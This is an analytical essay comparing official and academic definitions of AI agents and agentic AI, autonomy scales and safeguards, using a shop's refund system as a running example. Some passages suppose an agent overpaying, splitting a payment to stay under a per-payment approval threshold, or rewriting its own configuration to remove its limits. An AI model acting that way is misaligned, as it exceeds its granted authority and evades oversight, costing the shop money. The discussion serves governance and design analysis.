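Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, uses two definitions in its 2026 report on agentic AI. An "agent", in computing generally, is software or a system that carries out tasks with varying levels of sophistication and automation. Darous's survey gives the last word as "autonomy", which would be a higher bar, but the ICO's own example is automatic stock ordering. "Agentic AI" is a language model, or another large general-purpose model, that developers have connected to tools such as databases, memory and ways of acting on the world. This definition doesn't depend on the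 number of agents, though the ICO calls several agents working together a "multi-agent system".

So version C is agentic AI by the ICO's definition but not by the EDPS's, although the two data protection authorities wrote within about two months of each other. The ICO lists refunds among the things agents might automate "in future", but Keeta's customer-service agents, which Jiang and colleagues describe, already issue them.

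Tying the definition to language models usefully directs attention to the systems people are worried about. Any system that contains these models takes on their particular weaknesses, including a tendency to invent facts and a susceptibility to instructions planted in text. But the definition could become outdated, because it would exclude a system that planned and acted just as freely with some other kind of model, even though that system would pose many of the same problems. The AEPD reduces that risk by including small language models and models that also handle images or sound, while the ICO's term "foundation models" is already broader.

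### One term for everything

CIANum, France's advisory council on AI and digital policy, rejects the division between AI agents and agentic AI. The council's *Les intelligences artificielles à l’heure de la vague agentique* (2026) defines an AI agent as a computer program that can make decisions or carry out actions, including coordinating them, by relying on AI models. Under this definition, an agent may coordinate actions without belonging to a second category.

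CIANum prefers the term "agentic AI" for all such systems. It argues that talking about "agents" reduces the discussion to a choice between automation and human control, when the systems often combine the two and people may approve intermediate steps. The concern is reasonable, but it's hard to see how replacing "agents" with "agentic AI" would address it. The lowest degree on the note's scale of autonomy also includes ordinary cruise control, which falls outside the note's own definition because it keeps a car at a constant speed without relying on an AI model.

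Five months later, CIANum and the French data protection authority, CNIL (2026), published a joint note with a narrower definition. It defines agentic AI as a set of programs, based on *generative* AI models, that can take decisions autonomously, orchestrate complex actions and interact with outside services, with or without human approval. CIANum's February note had allowed for other kinds of model, such as those that process images. The joint note also describes the usual architecture as an orchestrating agent with specialised agents under it. CIANum had thus moved closer both to definitions based on language models and to those based on multiple agents.

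The Gouvernement du Québec's guide relates the terms differently again. It defines agentic AI as a category of system, and an AI agent as one concrete instance of it at work in a particular process. On that reading, the two terms can't conflict because every AI agent is an example of agentic AI, and Version C would be both.

### The refund system under each definition

The table applies these definitions to the four versions. Only the two verdicts marked † come more or less directly from the sources. The ICO excludes chatbots without external tools from the scope of its report, and the EDPS lists customer service among the individual agents that are not agentic AI.

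| Definition | A: chatbot | B: workflow | C: single agent | D: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tools in a loop" | No | No | Agent | Agents |
| Anthropic, December 2024 | No | Workflow, not an agent | Agent | Agents |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No | Depends on what counts as the system | Agent | Agents |
| European Commission | Probably not | Agent | Agent | Agents, sometimes called agentic AI |
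| OECD | No | Doubtful | AI agent | Agentic AI in structure, doubtful on duration |
| EDPS | No | Doubtful | AI agent, not agentic AI† | Agentic AI |
| AEPD | Only by its opening sentence | Only by its opening sentence | AI agent and agentic AI | AI agents and agentic AI |
| ICO | No† | Agent in the older sense, probably not agentic AI | Agentic AI | Agentic AI |
| CIANum | Probably not | Agentic AI | Agentic AI | Agentic AI |

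The definitions disagree most about Version B. It takes in a customer's message, processes it with an AI model and sends money, so it meets the Commission's and CIANum's definitions. It fails the loop formula and the 2024 test because the model never chooses an action. The definitions differ on whether the whole product has to act or the model inside it does.

In Anthropic's 2026 wording, an "AI system equipped with tools" could mean the complete workflow, which can pay customers. But Anthropic measured agents by the tool calls its models make, and version B's model makes none, so the study would not have counted it. Abel and colleagues argued that judgments about agency depend on where an observer draws the system's boundary, and version B is an ordinary commercial example. For a related reason, it is unclear whether the workflow meets the OECD and EDPS definitions. It uses software to achieve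 a goal, but it hardly adapts, and a programmer made nearly all its decisions before the first customer wrote in.

A buyer who wants to know whether money can leave the account without a person's approval would group versions B and C together, but one who wants to know how badly a strange message could mislead the system would separate them. A contract could refer to either property directly. If it says only "AI agent", the shop and its supplier may discover after a wrong refund that they meant different things.

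Everyone agrees on how "agent" applies to version C. They disagree only about "agentic AI", because they use that term in two different ways. They agree on what the system does, so testing the software could not settle the dispute.

Version D has the structure the OECD describes, with a coordinator that splits up the request and delegates. But a refund takes a few minutes and follows a written policy, while the OECD's description refers to extended periods and less predictable environments. A team that works briefly on a routine job could still count as agentic AI if those are typical features rather than requirements, as the word "generally" suggests.

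These definitions also help with agent washing, the practice of selling chatbots and assistants as agents, which Gartner warned about. The ICO has also seen sellers apply the term "AI agents" to chatbots that connect to no external tools. Apart from the AEPD's opening sentence, none of the definitions clearly includes Version A, and a buyer can expose it by asking what the product can change without a person. Version B is harder to object to, because a supplier that sells it as an AI agent can point to the Commission's wording, even if the customer expected something that could work out how to handle an unusual complaint.

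### Whether a team needs a name of its own

It is useful to distinguish a team of agents from a single agent because teams can fail in ways that a single agent can't. CIANum describes a frequent failure in which two agents interpret the same instruction differently, then make contradictory decisions or repeat each other's work. In version D, the policy agent might approve a "full refund", meaning the kettle's price of £40, while the payment agent takes the phrase to mean the order total and sends £65. Someone who inspected only one of them would find nothing wrong, because each would have done its job correctly as it understood it. CIANum adds that unforeseen behaviour becomes more likely as the number and variety of interacting agents grow.

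Coordination and long tasks also tend to go together because context windows are limited. A single agent has to fit its instructions and all its results into one window, or compress them as Codex does. Several agents have a window each, so a team can divide up a job that is too long for one window.

Agentic AI is not always the more autonomous of the two, though some people treat it that way. Suppose version C is a single agent that may refund any amount without approval, while version D is a team of agents that each handle one narrow step, with a person approving every payment. Version C is far more autonomous, but only version D is agentic AI under the EDPS's distinction. The EDPS's medical example has the same problem. Its team of four can request further tests but otherwise only suggests diagnoses and treatment options, whereas version C can move a customer's money.

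According to Anthropic, many of the most sophisticated agents in 2025, including its own Claude Code, used a single conversational thread. A definition that counts agents would also have ranked those systems below a few simple bots that passed forms to one another. Under such a definition, a developer could move a product up a category, from version C to version D, without adding any capability, by giving the same model four sets of instructions and dividing the existing tools among them.

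The OECD's definition holds up better against this objection because it doesn't rely only on the number of agents. It also includes long duration, unpredictable environments and minimal supervision, so a closely supervised team of weak agents would be a poor example of agentic AI. But it still doesn't properly describe a single agent that breaks down its own task and works unsupervised for hours in an unpredictable environment, since that agent has every listed feature except other agents to work with.

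Each of these features is useful for a buyer or regulator to know, but none can substitute for another. The AEPD points out that even agents in the same team may differ in their degree of autonomy and their range of tasks and tools. *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* (Bent, 2025) proposes setting minimum requirements for the word "agent" and then describing each system along several dimensions, including its autonomy, the complexity of its goals and its coherence over time. Without first having to settle whether version C is agentic, the shop could then record that it acts alone through six tools, usually for a few minutes, with no limit in the code on what it may refund.

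## Degrees of agency and autonomy

Bent's proposal to describe systems along several dimensions builds on work from 2023, when two groups of researchers asked to what degree a system is an agent, and in which respects, rather than whether it is one.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, listed four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

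- Underspecification: the system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out how.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- Goal-directedness: it behaves as if built to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions far ahead.

Chan and colleagues use a literature review to illustrate degrees of agency. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers and writes up the results. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the rest, so the user no longer decides which papers are relevant. Chan and colleagues distinguished agency from autonomy. Many factory robots have autonomy but not agency, because they run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making.

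Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI saw no clear line between "agents" and models like GPT-4. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, they described a system's "agenticness", which increases with the difficulty of its goals, the complexity of its environment, its ability to adapt to surprises and how little supervision it needs. A program that plays any board game expertly scores higher on environmental complexity than one that plays only chess.

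### Four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, turned the idea into numbered levels. They compared seven definitions of an agent, including Franklin and Graesser's, and settled on four properties. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment. Goal complexity depends on how many steps, subgoals and trade-offs a goal involves, and generality on the range of tasks a system can handle. Each has levels from 0 to 5, paraphrased here:

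| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as its principal dictates | Only observes | No goal | No task |
| 1 | Does one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Minor impact in a simulation | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One specific task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal must be ready to take over | Minor impact through people, or intermediate in a simulation | One goal, with a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks |
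| 3 | Does most tasks; needs input on critical decisions | Minor physical impact, intermediate through people, or comprehensive in a simulation | Several subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does everything in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the rest | Intermediate physical impact, or comprehensive through people | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most human cognitive domains |
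| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Comprehensive control of a physical environment | Can also generate its own goals | All human cognitive tasks |

The autonomy column adapts the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat its top level as a goal only if the system is contained, aligned and limited in what it can do, and *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues against building fully autonomous systems at all.

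A system's four scores make up its "agentic profile". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 3 for autonomy, 3 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality when it has tools. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 for each of the first three and 2 for generality. The car handles real streets by itself, and often nobody can undo what it does, but it only drives. Claude can work on many unrelated subjects, but it acts on the world mostly through the people who read its output.

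An agent's profile describes a specific deployment of a system, and the profile can change. New tools can raise a model's efficacy, and added memory can let it pursue more complex goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend reassessing each deployment regularly.

*Nature* published a version of the paper on 12 August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*. Its abstract, reproduced by The Living Library (an online collection of governance research), keeps the four dimensions but gives the profiles more prominence. It presents them as guidance for governance, whereas the 2025 preprint offered only an "opportunity" to develop better approaches. The levels and scores above come from the preprint.

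Version C, the single refund agent, would probably score 4 for autonomy, because it handles ordinary cases alone and can pass others to a person. Its one goal takes several steps, which is level 2, and its generality is 1 or 2.

The efficacy of an agent that issues refunds is hard to score on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which distinguishes simulated environments, "mediated" ones (where an agent affects the real world only through people) and physical ones (where it can act on tangible objects). A refund fits none of these, because the money is real, no person passes it on, and the agent touches no object. Much of what software agents now do is similar, so the scale needs a fourth kind of environment.

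### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, use a single scale. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's developers designed it to act without its user's involvement. With the same model, tools and environment, a developer could choose any of five levels, each named after the user's role. They illustrate all five with an agent that helps to write a report on generative AI in the United States:

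1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request.
2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent divide the tasks between them. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, asking for advice and preferences along the way. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.
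4. **Approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants a consequential action signed off.
5. **Observer.** The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but a lot of autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has a lot of agency and little autonomy.

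Applying the scale to a refund desk requires care over who counts as the user. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in version C is the customer. Asking a customer to approve her own refund wouldn't protect the shop, so the shop has to give the user's role to its staff. In version D, the team of agents, the coordinating agent is the payment agent's user, because users can also be AI systems. The payment agent could wait for approval before every consequential payment, as a level 4 agent should, and get it from the coordinating agent without any person seeing the request.

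Feng and colleagues propose using the levels in "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A government body, a nonprofit or a company could issue them. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The certifier would run private tests, then grant the certificate or ask for changes. If the shop later gave version C a tool for issuing store credit, it would have to renew the certificate, though a minor update could go through a faster review.

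Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent, which would help someone assembling a team. If every agent were at level 1, they would all wait for instructions, while a team of only level 5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer or audit it.

Feng and colleagues suggest using an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, the tester offers the kind of help a level 4 user would give, such as approvals, then level 3 help, and so on until it passes.

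This test fits badly with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. A refund agent that never asks for approval and often pays the wrong amount would fail the first round. The tester would then start looking for a lower level, even though the agent would still make payments without asking. A certificate meant to cap autonomy would have to be based on whether the agent waits for a person, rather than whether it needs one to do well.

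An agent's autonomy level is also a weak guide to how much harm it could do. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that needs one click of approval to earn money may be about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no approval.

### Action-space and autonomy

Singapore's framework addresses that problem with two axes, action-space and autonomy. IMDA defines action-space as the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. An agent may be confined to an isolated test environment or have access to the company's own systems or outside ones, and in each it may be able to change data or only read it. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide how to pursue its goal, which depends on whether its instructions set out a detailed procedure or leave matters to its judgment, and on how much people are involved. To describe human involvement, IMDA condenses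 the Knight paper's five roles into four.

IMDA illustrates the axes with a software-engineering agent. An agent that can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but can't change anything, has more autonomy and a smaller action-space. One that can browse the web and modify files, but only with approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure, has less autonomy and a larger action-space.

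The refund systems differ on both axes. The table is based on the assumption that, in version C, the shop has set a limit on each payment in the code behind the refund tool.

| System | Action-space | Who chooses the steps | Who approves a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: workflow | Pays only what the rule allows | Code | Nobody |
| C with a £50 limit | Pays up to £50 | The model | Nobody |
| C with a £500 limit | Pays up to £500 | The model | Nobody |
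| D: team | Can do what C does, with the tools divided among the agents | The models, including how to delegate | Nobody |

Version B is on the less autonomous side of IMDA's diagram because it follows a fixed procedure. But no person is involved in its payments, so it is highly autonomous by Feng and colleagues' definition, like the calculator agent. Version B shows that IMDA's autonomy axis combines two separate factors, who chooses the steps and who approves the result.

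Version D as a whole can do as much as version C, but each of its agents can do less. The order agent, for example, can't send money. The coordinator's freedom to delegate adds some autonomy, enough to raise it one level on the scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). That scale puts systems that act alone within set bounds at A3 and those that also delegate authority to others at A4, so version C is at A3 and version D's coordinator is at A4.

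Suppose the shop raises version C's limit from £50 to £500. The most the agent could overpay for the £40 kettle in a single payment was £10, but now it can send the full £65 for the order, and it can make far bigger mistakes with more expensive goods. The agent's autonomy hasn't changed, because the model, its instructions and the staff's role are the same. If the shop pays, hypothetically, 1,000 refunds a month and 2% of them go wrong, the most it could lose on those 20 payments rises from £1,000 to £10,000.

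IMDA treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact. It lists autonomy as a factor in likelihood, because more autonomous agents are less predictable, and the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions as factors in impact. Raising the refund limit mainly increases the impact. It might also make a bad refund more likely, since a bigger payout gives fraudsters more reason to try.

A £50 cap prevents version C from making a £65 payment, whereas a £50 threshold for human approval allows the payment once a member of staff agrees. Raising the approval threshold to £500 would increase version C's autonomy because it would make more decisions alone. A contract that mentions only "a £50 limit" doesn't specify whether the supplier has to build a cap or an approval threshold.

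### Whether one number is enough

A single level can hide most of the important differences between systems, though it is easy to write into a policy. The preprint's scores add up to nearly the same total for the Waymo car (14) and Claude with tools (13), even though the car needs a road-safety regulator and Claude could be used in any industry.

Scales that combine several properties in each level have the same problem. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, defines five levels by the range of an agent's functions, the user's control over it and its access to outside tools. Version C does one narrow job with six tools, which suggests a low level, but nobody approves its payments, which suggests a high one.

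A profile avoids this but is harder to use. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme for ExxonMobil, where lawyers and risk managers assess agents alongside engineers. They warn that such reviewers will apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it, so they want few levels with clear meanings. That is a good reason to keep each scale short, but it doesn't justify merging scales that measure different things.

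An agent can have different levels on the same scale for different tasks. IMDA describes an IT-support agent at the company Dayos that resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and waits for an engineer's approval. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. An overall level would hide these differences, but the agent's level for password resets is clear.

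### What a system can do and what it may do

Many scales also mix ability with permission. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy levels mostly describe what a system "can" do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of ways to measure agents, groups their scale with others that rely on capability tests. It contrasts these scales with a proposal by Feng and colleagues to measure how much involvement an agent requests.

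If oversight depended only on ability, version A, the chatbot, would need heavy supervision whenever the shop installed a stronger model, even though it still couldn't pay anyone. Judging by permission alone would make a very capable agent look harmless even if the restriction on it were weak.

Zheng and colleagues use separate scales for an agent's capability and its permission. The capability scale ranges from pattern recognition to running an entire operation, and the permission scale ranges from tasks a person starts and controls to decisions the organisation has fully delegated. An agent's capability sets the highest level of permission it could have. Reviewers then weigh the risk and choose that level or a lower one. If even the lowest level is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system. ExxonMobil applied this method to a data-engineering agent and chose to give it less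 permission than its capability would have allowed.

Their permission scale also includes reversibility. At the third level, an agent's actions need human approval, a way to undo them or some other means of limiting the damage, while at the fourth they may be irreversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. That seems right for refunds, because a manager's approval doesn't make it easier to recover money sent to the wrong customer.

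*Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* instead classifies agents by what their design makes possible, arguing that permissions and monitoring can't be guaranteed to keep a capable agent below what its design allows. It compares such an agent to an employee who has full administrator access but, by company policy, uses it only for a few everyday tasks.

This is a serious worry for an agent that can run code and rewrite its own configuration, since it may be able to remove its own limits. It is less of a worry for version C. None of its six tools can change the payment limit, and the code behind the refund tool will reject a £600 request however the model words it. If the limit appeared only in the agent's instructions, it would depend on the model following them every time. An assessment of version C should therefore record what enforces each permission as well as what the permission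 is. (What agents do in practice can differ again from both ability and permission, and Anthropic studies it by measuring how long its coding agent runs before a person intervenes.)

### Where the law could draw a line

Degrees of autonomy are awkward for the law, because a court has to decide whether or not a rule applies. Interface draws on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. As Interface describes it, the person in charge of a self-driving car isn't criminally liable for the way the car drives while it is driving itself, and responsibility moves to the manufacturer or software developer. Interface suggests a similar approach for agents, with users bearing more of the liability at levels 1 to 3 and less at levels 4 and 5. Developers would then have a reason to build in approval steps, since an agent with more human control would carry less legal risk for them.

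Interface acknowledges several weaknesses in the analogy. Cars operate in a more bounded setting than general-purpose agents, and they need official authorisation before going on the road. When the brief came out in April 2025, no self-driving cars were in use on British roads, so there was little evidence that the liability rules worked. There was also no settled way to measure an agent's level. Users with no liability might also deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly, so Interface wants them to keep some responsibility for choosing and overseeing their agents.

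That last problem is especially clear at the refund desk. The shop chooses version C's tools, its payment limit and whether staff check refunds, whereas a passenger in a self-driving car doesn't design its controls. If the developer became liable whenever nobody checked, the shop could reduce its own liability by removing the checks.

The law can set a threshold without giving each system one overall level of agency. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring three properties: how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. Regulators could then set limits for particular fields and a ceiling to prevent harm to society as a whole. The measurements rely on the model's internal representations, which would be hard for a shop or a court to check.

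A limit on action-space is easier to verify. A rule could require a person to approve any automated refund above a certain amount, and it would apply to versions B, C and D without anyone having to decide which of them are agents. The threshold would have to apply to the total for each order. If it were £50 per payment, version C could settle a £65 claim by sending £50 and then £15, perhaps only because that was the quickest way to pay the customer.

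## Should safeguards be part of the definition?

A rule that caps refunds can apply to any system that pays them, whatever people call it. Some definitions go further and make safeguards part of what an AI agent is. They reflect a common demand that agents have governance "built in", which can mean three quite different things:

- A claim about definition: a system without safeguards isn't agentic AI.
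- A claim about design: such a system is agentic AI, but nobody ought to build or use it.
- A claim about institutions: whatever safeguards the system has, some person or organisation must answer for the harm it does.

Suppose the shop runs version C, the single refund agent, with no payment limit, no log and nobody checking, and the agent refunds £65 for a £40 kettle. If the claim about definition is right, the shop never had an agent, whereas under the claim about design it had one that it shouldn't have used. The claim about institutions concerns who bears the £25 loss, which needn't depend on whether the software is called an agent.

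Shavit and colleagues hold the institutional claim without the definitional one. They define agentic systems partly by how little direct supervision they need, treat safeguards as practices to adopt, and want at least one "human entity" (a person or a company) to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. In their example, a user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have kept the power to make purchases, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent, so each can blame the others. A definition that excluded the assistant because it lacked safeguards wouldn't help the user get the money back.

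Similarly, compliance with Singapore's agentic AI framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

There is less agreement on who should be responsible for what an agent does. Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*. One of them, by Hughes and colleagues, favours giving agents limited legal personhood, so that they could make contracts and bear responsibility themselves. Lior, a legal scholar, rejects that idea and would put most of the liability on manufacturers.

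### Definitions with and without safeguards

Osmond and Jego found technical inaccuracies in all eleven frameworks they compared. They propose their own definition, assembled from the documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI. They define an agentic AI system as one that pursues goals through multi-step actions "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set", while "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails".

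The guardrails probably came from the developers. OpenAI's *Building agents*, a page that Osmond and Jego cite, defines an agent as an AI system with instructions, guardrails and access to tools. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* lists a model, tools and guardrails as an agent's three key elements. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, the 2025 guide that separates agents from applications whose model doesn't control the workflow, describes agents as "always operating within clearly defined guardrails".

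OpenAI doesn't consistently treat guardrails as part of what defines an agent. Just after its definition, *Building agents* counts any system that is connected to other systems and acts on a user's input as an agent. It later describes an agent as a model, instructions and tools, lists guardrails separately, and tells developers that they "might want to include" them. The first sample agent in the practical guide, a weather agent, has only a name, instructions and one tool. If guardrails were part of the definition, a system without them would not be an agent, so the definitions are better read as advice.

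Singapore's framework seems to have moved towards including safeguards, though neither version mentions one in the sentence that defines agentic AI. In January 2026, IMDA listed only six core components of an agent, such as the model, its memory and its tools. In May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, it added logging and controls, which include access limits, guardrails and human approvals. IMDA calls the original six "enabling components" and says only that an agent "usually also has" the other two.

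IMDA also changed its definition of action-space, which in January was the range of actions an agent is permitted to take and by May was the range it can take. Under the May wording, an agent without limits simply has a larger action-space.

Researchers are divided too. The review *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) makes governance and safety a layer of the architecture, with an engine that evaluates every action and can block it, pass it to a person or shut the system down. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) lists internal guardrails among an agent's parts, although its main definition requires only a task in ordinary language and a sequence of actions that a language model determines as it runs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names four capacities that make a system agentic (perception, reasoning, action and memory), none of which is a safeguard. It also describes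 what popular toolkits for building agents leave to the deployer, such as adding enforcement for individual actions when using OpenAI's toolkit.

Many definitions treat a lack of supervision as a mark of agentic AI. The OECD refers to minimal human supervision, and Osmond and Jego quote guidance from New South Wales in which agents act "with little or no human input". Raji and Bashir list eight attributes of agentic AI from the papers they reviewed, and none is a safeguard. They found autonomy, which they describe as working with little or no human intervention, in 15 of the 21 papers. Their own definition refers to "little or no human oversight", but they later describe agentic AI as acting "within its guardrail".

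The two kinds of definition are compatible when the guardrail doesn't depend on a person, as with a payment limit in code. They conflict only when the safeguard is human approval, which IMDA counts as a control. The more approvals the shop adds to version C, the less version C resembles a system that needs minimal supervision. If a rule strictly applied the minimal-supervision definition, the shop might escape the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every refund without reading any.

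### The case for including safeguards

The strongest case relies on the everyday sense of an agent as someone's representative. OpenAI hints at it in the practical guide, which presents guardrails among the characteristics that let an agent act "reliably and consistently on behalf of a user". Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. An AI agent acts for a principal.
2. Acting for someone means staying within the authority they have given.
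3. A system can stay within its authority only if it has some means of doing so.

It follows that a system with no such means isn't an AI agent.

Anyone who uses "agent" to mean anything that senses and acts can reject the idea that an agent needs a principal, someone it acts for. Raji and Bashir found both meanings in their review, with some papers treating agentic AI as the autonomous pursuit of goals and others as representation of a principal. Requiring a principal is reasonable for a refund desk agent, which is there to act for the shop.

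It may still be unclear whose authority counts. Raji and Bashir report that Lior would identify the principal by its involvement, its supervisory power and its ability to control the agent directly, and allows for more than one principal. If the supplier hosts version C and can replace its model overnight, the supplier might be a principal as well as the shop.

The second premise, that acting for someone means staying within their authority, is the weakest. Human representatives sometimes exceed their authority without ceasing to be representatives. A shop assistant who refunds a customer too much still works for the shop, which is why the shop can discipline them. Raji and Bashir summarise the legal scholar Kolt's argument that an AI agent may breach its duty of loyalty by failing to act in its principal's best interest. An AI system couldn't breach an agent's duty unless it already counted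 as an agent. IMDA includes "unauthorised actions" among the things that can go wrong with agents.

A defender could reply that an assistant who oversteps isn't acting for the shop at that moment. That may be true, but it's a judgment about one action. By the same reasoning, version C would be acting for the shop when it sent £40 and for nobody when it sent £65, and we still wouldn't know what kind of system it is.

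The premise is more plausible if it is only that a representative *ought* to stay within its authority. But the conclusion then becomes that an agent ought to have some means of staying within its limits, which is the claim about design.

Even if the argument worked, it would justify only the safeguards that protect the principal. O'Keefe and colleagues, whose work is also in Raji and Bashir's review, want agents to refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them, and warn of "AI henchmen" that have no legal duties. Suppose the shop told version C to reject every claim for a faulty kettle, including claims from customers who were legally owed a refund. The agent could obey and stay within the authority it had been given, while those customers went without their refunds.

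The third premise, that staying within limits requires some means, is hard to deny, but it doesn't specify what counts as a means. Authority can be implied as well as stated. The shop may never have written "don't refund the mugs when only the kettle is cracked", because any employee would understand that. Programmers can't put every unspoken limit into code, so an agent also has to rely on the model's interpretation of its instructions.

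A definition that requires safeguards excludes almost nothing if instructions count as a safeguard, because nearly every agent has instructions. If only restrictions in code count, it excludes agents whose limits are written in the prompt, even though OpenAI's practical guide includes guardrails under "instructions". Osmond and Jego seem to prefer restrictions in code. They criticise a proposal for AI that would check its own actions against a treaty, arguing that a model's reasoning about its own tool calls is "not a structural constraint".

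But restrictions in code are also nearly universal. Version C can't delete the shop's customer records because none of its six tools does that. Osmond and Jego describe an agent's behaviour as strictly bounded by its prompt, its tool permissions and the code around it. On that view, every agent operates within some limits, so the reference to guardrails in their definition adds little. To exclude the unguarded version C, they would have to specify *adequate* guardrails, and adequacy is a standard for judging agents.

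### Being an agent and being a good one

Making safeguards part of the definition of an AI agent seems to confuse being an agent with being a good one. A car with no brakes is still a car, which is why it is dangerous to drive.

One way to test whether safeguards belong in the definition is to remove parts of version C. Without its tools, it becomes a chatbot like version A. If code chooses the steps instead of the model, it becomes a workflow like version B. If the shop removes the log and the payment limit, the agent still chooses tool calls and sends money, with less to stop it from sending too much. IMDA makes roughly the same division between components that enable an agent to work and those that make it safe and reliable.

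OpenAI also undermines the business guide's definition by explaining in the same guide that agents "require guardrails" because they can plan, adapt and act across multiple tools. This is a good reason to add guardrails to an agent, but it implies that the system is already an agent without them.

Some words do have a standard built into them, though. A lifejacket that sinks is hardly a lifejacket, because lifejackets are for keeping people afloat. An agent is for getting something done, so perhaps it has to do that reasonably well. A program that paid random amounts to random customers would barely count as a refund agent. Shavit and colleagues describe agentic systems as reliable enough that, in certain defined circumstances, a reasonable user could trust them to act on complex goals.

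This shows that some minimum level of competence may belong in the definition. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a log, an approval step or an off-switch, because a system can be competent without any of them. OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal-assistant agents, can compile research, handle customer enquiries and debug code. IMDA notes that it was released with "limited security controls", but still calls it an AI agent platform.

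### Which systems would escape the rules

If a law adopted a definition that includes safeguards, suppliers could also argue that systems without them are exempt. Suppose the law required every "agentic AI system" that makes payments to keep a record of them, and defined the term as Osmond and Jego do. A shop that runs version C with a payment limit and a log would be covered and would already comply. But if another shop runs version C with neither, its supplier could argue that the system doesn't operate within guardrails, so it isn't agentic AI and doesn't need to keep records.

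A court might reject that argument. It could read the words about guardrails as describing how the system is supposed to operate, or decide that version C's written instructions counted as guardrails. But the careless shop would still have had an argument unavailable to the careful shop, only because it had left out the safeguards. A supplier might hesitate to add a payment limit if doing so brought new legal duties.

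A definition that required safeguards could exclude platforms such as OpenClaw. IMDA applied its framework for agentic AI to OpenClaw and advised against using it as it stands in critical systems, including those that handle financial transactions. If IMDA had defined agents as systems with adequate controls, OpenClaw's makers could have argued that the framework didn't apply.

Definitions that require a lot of autonomy can also leave gaps. Osmond and Jego warn that if regulators define agentic AI as systems at autonomy level 4 or 5, they create "a *de facto* safe harbour" for agents at level 3. By level 3 they mean systems in which a single model plans and carries out several steps but doesn't persist beyond the task. These systems already have tools and a loop, which Osmond and Jego consider the source of the risk.

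Version C fits that description. Osmond and Jego criticise two definitions of agentic AI, from the EDPS and a European Commission report, that would exclude it because they require several agents. A rule that used either definition would cover only version D, the team, even though version C could lose the shop as much money.

Osmond and Jego don't explain which scale their levels come from, and they later reject levels of autonomy because they think a system becomes agentic through a change of structure. Their warning doesn't depend on the numbers, however, because a rule that begins with elaborate systems will miss simpler ones that have the same tools and permissions.

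The gap also matters only for rules that depend on a definition of "agentic AI". The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't define the term. The argument is therefore mainly a warning to people drafting new rules or contracts.

It also counts against Osmond and Jego's own definition. Requiring agents to operate within guardrails could exempt the least guarded systems, just as requiring several agents exempts single ones. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a small, older model "highly agentic" if it runs in a loop and can write to a database, and they don't mention guardrails. That description would be a better basis for a rule, because removing a system's safeguards wouldn't exempt it.

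### One definition for buyers and another for the law

The definition can vary with its purpose. A buyer can use one that requires safeguards, while lawmakers use one that covers agents with or without them.

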